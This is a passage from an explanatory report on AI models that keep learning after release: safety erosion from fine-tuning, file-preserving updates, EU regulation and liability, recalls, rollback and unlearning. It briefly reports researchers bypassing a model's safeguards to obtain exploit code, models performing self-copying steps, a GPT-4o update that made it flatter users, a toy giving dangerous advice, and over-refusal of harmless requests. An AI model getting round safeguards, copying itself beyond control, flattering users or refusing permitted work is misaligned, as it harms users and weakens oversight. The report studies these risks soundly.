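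Other models and subjects give less regular results. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 combinations of model and harmless training data, and the average refusal rate fell in 15 of them. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in a Qwen model and by 64.5 in a small Llama model, so the subject of the training data does not reliably predict the damage. The researchers ran each combination only once, and their company makes the software they used to measure and repair the damage.

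General tests can also miss harm in a particular job. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, it still refused 87.5 percent of ordinary harmful requests, down from 91.5 percent. But the training worsened an existing fault. In tests of fair lending, the share of the model's answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67 to 96 percent.

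These measurements are less precise than they look. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the training set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. Results also depend on the choice of test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A single safety score for each update is therefore weak evidence, though noise is unlikely to explain 18 increases out of 18.

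Further training can quickly stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing what it needs to refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which had refused almost every harmful request complied with as many as 85.7 percent after training on 100 harmless examples. In a comparable test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. The signal for refusing remained inside the model, but the signal for complying had become stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Similarly, the forgotten facts about Zorvathine had left traces in the weights even when the model could no longer use them.

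Makers can prevent most of the erosion, but the assistant may then refuse more harmless requests. A kitchen assistant, for example, might refuse to explain how to kill a lobster. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each round of training and kept the model's predictions on those examples close to the original model's. Mistral then complied with 7.4 percent of harmful requests, far fewer than before any training, but it refused 61.5 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 13.0 percent originally.

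When the researchers kept the predictions close but did not train on the example answers, Mistral complied with 46.7 percent of harmful requests and refused 18.1 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming. This avoided both extremes but kept most of the original model's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

These experiments used small models and narrow training, mostly without the safety examples that the developer of a leading model would normally include. None of them trained on live feedback, so they don't show how fast CodeBot would change. But they show that ordinary training on harmless work can be enough to weaken a model's refusals, so CodeBot's could weaken even if its users never argued with them. A maker that updates weights needs to repeat its safety tests after each update, and the tests should cover both harmful compliance and needless refusals.

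### Learning inside a file that stays the same

Limiting how far an update can move the weights may be an alternative to retesting everything. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that leaves the released file unchanged. The paper points out that test reports, safety reviews and approvals all refer to a specific file, and that ordinary training produces a different one.

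The method uses the gaps that compression leaves. A 4-bit file stores one of 16 codes for each weight, along with a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5, so a weight can move from 0.50 to 0.53 and still have the same code. Training moves weights only inside these intervals:

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* × tanh(*u*)

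Here *ŵ* is the value in the file, *M* is slightly less than the distance from *ŵ* to the nearer edge of the interval, and *u* is a number that training adjusts. Because tanh(*u*) is always between −1 and 1, the weight can't reach the edge. With *M* = 0.049 and tanh(*u*) = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.529. The assistant runs with the new value, but the released file still holds the code for 0.50, and the update is in a separate file.

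Liu and colleagues prove that weights inside their intervals round back to the released codes, provided the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. They also check every weight the method constrains. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 6.9 billion such weights rounded back correctly after each of six updates. A smaller model also went through two six-task sequences without periodic renewal of the file. In each sequence, one weight out of 1.4 billion was outside its interval after the sixth update.

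The method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned six tasks in turn and rehearsed the old ones, it kept at least 92.8 percent of its initial performance on every earlier task. But in one run, its score just after training on each new task fell from 0.76 for the first to 0.38 for the last. The compressed file also stays the same for only a limited number of updates, because the intervals fill up as weights move towards the edges. The researchers renewed the file twice during the six tasks, and each renewal changed about a third of the codes.

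A model's behaviour can change even when its file does not. In the same six-task run, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 67.7 to 54.0. The limits protected the file but did little to prevent this 13.7-point drop. A comparison model trained without them lost 14.5 points.

A failed training run gives a more extreme example. The researchers moved all the model's weights back inside their intervals, so the weights still rounded to the approved file, but the model had a perplexity of 2.1 million. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy penalty, and a working model scored about 10 on ordinary text. The failed model did worse than it would have by guessing tokens at random.

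Liu and colleagues say that the updated model is a different function and that they don't claim the release's validation carries over to it. A tester would have to test the updated weights, but the method preserves an exact reference to compare them with.

This also bears on a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to require new tests whenever a learning system drifts beyond a set distance from the version that testers evaluated. Such a rule needs a distance that tracks behaviour. For a small change *δ* in the weights, the average change in the model's predictions is approximately

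½ *δ*ᵀ*F* *δ*

where *F* is a table of how sensitive the predictions are to every pair of weights. With 6.9 billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A simplified version that considers each weight separately underestimated the real drift by a factor of 16 for small changes and 383 for large ones.

Monitoring a model's internals can't yet replace testing its behavior after it changes. The Initiative suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction of a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, using a scale on which 1 means no change. One trained version of Mistral scored 0.976 and complied with 46.7 percent of harmful requests. Another had changed more, scoring 0.718, but complied with only 1.0 percent. For now, a maker can use a limit on this drift to decide when to retest the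 model.

### Changes that need a new approval

The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to put a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps decide whom to hire, through a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance, or that changes the system's intended purpose.

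The Act allows systems to keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that this covers systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". For example, the provider of a hiring system could plan to retrain it every month and specify the data, the tests and the lowest acceptable scores.

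It is less clear how specific the plan must be. A provider can fix the training procedure and limits beforehand, but not the resulting weights. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a hiring system on its latest twelve months of applications. The procedure is routine, but it may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies calls the definition of substantial modification vague.

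Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if a hiring system ranks graduates of one college too low, the company hires few of them, and the next round of training data contains few examples of their success.

These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 CERRE described an agreement to postpone them, and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

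The high-risk rules would not cover the family's kitchen assistant, even if its weights changed every hour, because planning dinners and answering questions are not high-risk uses. The rules might apply if the assistant also operated the safety cut-off on a gas cooker. The company behind the assistant's language model has separate duties for general-purpose models.

A new use can make the rules apply without any technical change. CERRE interprets them to mean that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose assistant. So a café that did this with the kitchen assistant's software would have duties that the family doesn't. If the café's manager only asked the assistant to summarise a few CVs, the legal position would be less clear.

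The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Such a plan could cover an assistant sold to calculate insulin doses from meals, but not one that suggests recipes.

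### Who pays when a product learns something harmful

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does cover the ordinary kitchen assistant. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable when a defective product injures someone. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it.

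Suppose a company sells the assistant in 2027 and keeps training it on users' reactions. Users rate short answers highly, so it learns to leave out warnings. It then recommends a sauce to a guest with a peanut allergy without mentioning that it contains peanuts, and the guest ends up in hospital.

A court would ask whether the assistant was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Article 7 requires the court to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the assistant. A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The company therefore couldn't escape liability just by arguing that the assistant was safe when sold and learned something dangerous later.

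Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the same would probably hold if the training happened on the device. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a family that built its own assistant from a hobbyist's free model might have no claim against the hobbyist.

The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This would be harder to argue about an assistant that keeps learning after release, because there is published evidence that harmless training can weaken safety behaviour.

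The guest would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That could be very difficult if the weights had changed hundreds of times since the sale. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include saved checkpoints and update records. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and the guest shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that the defect or link exists unless the company disproves it.

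Fixed weights don't protect a maker from such claims, because the court looks at the safety of the whole product. If the assistant had repeated the bad advice about bottling beans and someone had fallen ill, the family could argue that the assistant should have detected the danger. The family couldn't claim under the directive for a spoiled dinner, or merely because a newer assistant gives better answers.

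## Controlling, rolling back and withdrawing a system

Suppose the kitchen assistant starts telling families to boil home-bottled beans for ten minutes, and its maker wants to withdraw it. The maker first has to reach the copies. It can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it has to wait for phones and speakers to install an update, and it can't reach a file that strangers have downloaded. According to the fifth premise, withdrawal is hard if the assistant keeps learning, but these limits are the same whether or not it does.

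### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the company received a US government order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

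The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the fault was too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, but the company ran these tests itself and cited them in its own defence. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the danger.

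The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

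Anthropic could restore Fable 5 quickly because switching a model off doesn't delete its weights. The company, or a government acting through it, can stop a hosted model for everyone and later bring it back. If the model also runs on other companies' clouds, those companies have to act too. Anthropic had to restore access separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

A maker can also withdraw a hosted model in part. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

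### Cutting off a model without stopping the product

Withdrawing a model may not withdraw the products built on it. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, had talked to the group's testers at length about sex. The bear's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a different model, it had told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit.

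The bear was soon on sale again. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* found it on FoloToy's website for $99, where it ran on a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reports that sales restarted after a one-week audit and that customers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 for their bear. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access. The reports may describe different days, but in both, FoloToy restored the bear's ability to talk by connecting it to another model.

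OpenAI could therefore stop GPT-4o from answering through the bear, but it couldn't take the bear off the market. FoloToy could, and because the model ran on a server, it could also change the model used by every bear it had already sold. Neither step required parents to send the toy back.

### When the servers close

The same dependence on servers can end a product that nobody wanted to withdraw. In December 2024 an investor pulled out of Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children aged 5 to 10. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that Embodied expected every Moxie to stop working within days, because all of the robot's abilities needed a constant connection to the company's cloud. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that it couldn't offer refunds and that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice. The FAQs included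 a letter to help parents explain the shutdown to their children.

The FAQ also said that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally. A few weeks later, Embodied released software that did much of this. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners could keep the robot working with a home server, but they first had to install a final update. Embodied's servers were due to close by 30 January 2025, and the company offered no technical support. The release therefore mainly helped parents who heard about the update in time and could set up a server.

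Humane gave owners of its AI Pin, a small assistant worn on clothing, no such option. The company, which had raised $230 million from investors (Fortune, 2025), sold its business to HP in February 2025, less than a year after the pin reached customers. Engadget's *All of Humane's AI Pins will stop working in 10 days* explains that the pins would lose calls, messages, AI queries and cloud access on 28 February, though owners could still check the battery level. Humane planned to delete all remaining customer data at the same time, and it offered refunds only to people still within the 90-day return period.

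Moxie and the pin were easy to withdraw in the technical sense. Their owners would have been better off if it had been harder.

### Removing a model from ten million devices

A maker has less control over a model that runs on the user's own device. Apple faced a version of this problem when its phones began showing false summaries of news alerts, including a claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Willison (2024) understood that the phones generated these summaries themselves, using Apple's 3-billion-parameter model.

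The BBC complained about Apple's AI news summaries in December 2024. Apple promised an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary, then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 after more criticism. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the change came with the test version of Apple's next software update. Apple left the feature on for other apps and put those summaries in italics. Because Apple withdrew only one use of the model, it didn't need to remove the model from anyone's phone.

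Suppose a maker has sold 10 million kitchen assistants that run a model on the device, and it issues an update that disables the model. Within a month, 90 percent of the devices install the update, while 2 percent never connect to the internet again. At that point 1 million copies still work. Of these, 200,000 will never receive the update, and the other 800,000 will receive it eventually.

If the devices that do reconnect keep updating at the same rate, the number of working copies after *t* months is

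*N*(*t*) = 200,000 + 9,800,000 × 0.0816*ᵗ*

where 0.0816 is the share of reconnecting devices that haven't updated after one month (800,000 out of 9,800,000).

| Time since the maker issued the update | Copies still working |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 |
| 1 week | 5,660,000 |
| 1 month | 1,000,000 |
| 2 months | 265,000 |
| 3 months | 205,000 |

The later figures are probably too low, since people who haven't updated within a month tend to be slow to update. The first month matters more. If each working device answers one food question a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, the devices will give about 114 dangerous answers that month. A maker that switched off a hosted model for the same 10 million devices within an hour could expect fewer than one dangerous answer.

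One way to reach even the lost devices is to design the assistant to stop working unless it has contacted the company's server in the past seven days. Every copy would then stop within a week of the maker's decision, unless the owner had tampered with it. But if the company went bankrupt and its server closed, every assistant would stop within a week too, as Moxie did. A maker has to choose between these risks before it sells the first device.

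### If every device has trained its own adapter

Now suppose that each of the 10 million devices has trained its own adapter, the small set of extra weights that fits a model to its owner. After a month, 1 million copies still work, as before, including the 200,000 that will never reconnect. But these copies no longer behave alike, so testing one doesn't establish how the others answer.

If the fault is in the original model, the maker has to replace that model on every device. An adapter trained with the old model may work badly with the new one, because training fitted it to the old weights. Most owners would then have to repeat the training, which is slow on a phone and drains the battery.

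If the fault is in the adapters, the maker can delete them. The original weights stayed frozen during training, so each device goes back to exactly the model the maker tested. But the maker can't easily find out which adapters are faulty. An adapter with 30 million weights takes up about 60 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Collecting all 10 million adapters would require 600 terabytes of storage and mean uploading files trained on people's private records. The maker could instead send test questions to the devices and have each one report only whether it passed, but the 200,000 lost devices would never receive the questions.

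An adapter can also come back if the owner restores the device from an old backup that includes it, and the faulty behaviour may return too. The update has to check for the adapter each time the device starts.

### Weights that anyone can copy

The maker of an open-weight model can remove a faulty version from its website, ask other sites to do the same, warn users and publish a corrected version. These steps slow the spread of the faulty model, but they don't disable copies already downloaded. Those copies run without the maker's servers, and their users don't have to install an update.

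The 200,000 lost kitchen assistants cannot multiply and will gradually wear out, but people can keep copying a downloaded file. If 50,000 people have the file and 49,999 delete it, the last person can still put it back online. The weights also remain in use in models that other developers have built from them. Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so removing Kimi K2.5 from the internet would leave Composer 2 running.

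The permanence of published weights is an advantage for people who depend on a model. If GPT-4o's users had had its weights and computers able to run them, nobody could have taken the model away from them. But a maker that publishes weights cannot reliably withdraw them, so it has to find serious faults before release. This is true even if the model never learns anything afterwards.

In controlled tests, institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute have found that some advanced models can carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers.

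### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and then restored it, in the everyday sense of "withdrew". The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal more narrowly and distinguishes it from recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* sets out. Withdrawal means any measure to stop an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. If a shop sends its unsold kitchen assistants back to the maker, that is a withdrawal. If the maker switches off those already in use, that is closer to a recall, even though no one has to send a device back.

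The definition of recall refers to systems made available to "deployers". A café that uses a kitchen assistant is a deployer, but the Act doesn't count people who use a system privately, such as a family at home. General EU product safety rules cover recalls of ordinary consumer goods.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. Like the other high-risk duties, this one doesn't apply yet.

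The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. It can ask a provider for documents under Article 91. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* lets it access and evaluate the model with help from independent experts. *Article 93*, from the same source, lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

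artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which this power applies. The suspensions, retirements and shutdowns described here all happened earlier, so none of them tested it. The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, which are rules about who may receive a technology and were not designed as a way to recall a faulty product. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

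A request under Article 93 could stop a hosted model in Europe as quickly as the American order stopped Fable 5. The Commission could make the publisher of an open-weight model take the file down, but copies already on people's computers would keep working.

### What people lose when a model goes

OpenAI could easily switch off GPT-4o, but objections from users delayed its retirement. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, and then brought it back. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying customers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 the company gave two weeks' notice of the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

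That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share may also understate how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, if OpenAI counted users whose plans didn't offer the option.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Their writers valued relationships they had formed with the model over time, but they also questioned whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had made the decision fairly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 27 percent. Some writers had built their working methods around GPT-4o, and 6 percent of posts expressed both practical dependence and attachment. People who join a campaign to save a model aren't typical of its users, so these percentages apply only to the campaign.

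Some users tried to keep GPT-4o by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported shortly before the retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still connect their own software to GPT-4o, but this wasn't quite the model people knew from ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI removed developers' access to ChatGPT's own edition on 17 February. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, before several updates that users had become used to.

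GPT-4o's weights did not change as people talked to it, so this dependence did not require continual learning. People had learned how to work with the model, and some had grown fond of it. An assistant that adapted its weights to each person would probably be even harder to give up, because no replacement would come with the same adjustments.

Shutting down a robot can distress the children who use it. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset by the Moxie shutdown, then asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether such a service should have to continue after its maker closes. Supporters suggested giving robots basic functions that work offline, while opponents pointed to the cost and the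 risk of unhealthy dependence. The video probably influenced the answers, and 72 people can't represent the country.

Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied Embodied's messages and owners' reactions online. They concluded that the company left parents to handle the emotional and technical work of ending the product, and they recommended that makers design a robot's last conversations as carefully as its first. A maker retiring a product for business reasons can usually offer a gradual goodbye if it plans for one while it still has money, but a maker that must stop a dangerous toy immediately can't.

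### Choosing what to restore

Continual learning matters more when a maker wants to undo a fault while keeping the product running. With numbered releases, the maker can go back to the previous version, which it has already tested and used. OpenAI took about a day to do this after an update made GPT-4o flatter people.

Suppose instead that the kitchen assistant learns from its users and gets new weights every five hours, like Composer. It picks up the bad advice about beans on 1 May, and nobody notices until 21 May. The maker has released 96 checkpoints in those 20 days. It could restore the last one from April, but that would also remove everything useful the assistant has learned since. If one of the 96 updates fixed a different danger, such as a habit of forgetting nut allergies, the rollback would bring that danger back. The maker would need to retest the April version for faults it has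 discovered since then.

A slower option is to go back to April and repeat the training without the bad examples. This is straightforward if the assistant learns by predicting text and the maker has kept all the training data. It is harder with Composer's method, because the reactions from May were to checkpoints that the repeated training would not produce. The maker would have to correct for the difference or collect new reactions, which could take another 20 days.

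The advice may also remain elsewhere after the maker restores the weights. The assistant may have written "boil bottled beans for ten minutes" in a family's notes, which the restored model would read and repeat. If the maker had used the faulty assistant's answers to train another model, as SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5's to train Grok 4.6, the second model could have learned the mistake too. A full rollback has to cover the memory store, the surrounding software and any models trained on the faulty model's output.

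### Removing a single lesson

It would be simpler to remove only the bean advice. Attempts to do this with a model's weights are called machine unlearning. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples.

The surest way to remove the influence of particular examples is to retrain the model without them, but that can take as much computation as the original training. Developers can reduce this work by dividing the data in advance into, say, 20 parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove an example, they then retrain only the model whose part contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. This method suits simple prediction tasks better than language models, which benefit from training on all the data together.

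Most methods for language models adjust the finished weights instead. A basic version minimises

*L*(keep) − *λL*(forget)

where *L*(keep) is the average prediction penalty on text the model should still handle well, *L*(forget) is the penalty on the text to remove, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. If it originally gave "ten" a probability of 0.6 in the sentence about boiling beans, the penalty for that word was 0.51. Lowering the probability to 0.01 raises the penalty to 4.6.

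The penalty has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total by making the model worse and worse at the unwanted text. Because the same weights also store other knowledge, this can damage the model's answers about cooking in general. Later methods limit the damage, for example by training the model to give a harmless answer instead of pushing it further and further from the old one.

It is also hard to tell whether the lesson is gone. A model may stop giving the advice in reply to ordinary questions but still give it when someone words the question differently or asks in another language. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by giving a model a little further training, sometimes on related facts. This may be because traces of the knowledge remain in the model, as they did when Qwen3 forgot facts about Zorvathine.

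A good test therefore compares the treated model with one that never saw the examples, and checks whether both learn the advice at the same speed. If the treated model learns it much faster, it had kept some trace of the advice. For the kitchen assistant, this comparison could cost more than restoring April's weights, since the maker would have to train the second model too.

Deleting a stored note is much cleaner, as long as every copy goes too.

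| Where the bean advice sits | How to remove it | What else the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| A stored note | Delete the note and its copies | Nothing |
| A separate adapter | Delete the adapter | Everything else that the adapter learned |
| Weights, with an earlier checkpoint saved | Restore a checkpoint from before the advice | Everything learned since then |
| Weights, without going back | Unlearning | Possibly related skills, and the advice may return |

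A developer who wants to correct individual lessons reliably has good reason to store them as notes outside the main weights. Finding the right note among hundreds of thousands could still take work, but the developer can search them, which nobody can do with individual weights.

Imperfect unlearning may be good enough for a hosted model, because users can't retrain it to bring the advice back and the maker can add a filter that catches the advice if it reappears. If the assistant keeps learning from users, the filter also has to cover its training data, or the assistant may learn the same advice again from the next family that posts it. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filter and retrain the weights, and people who downloaded the model before the unlearning can still use that version.
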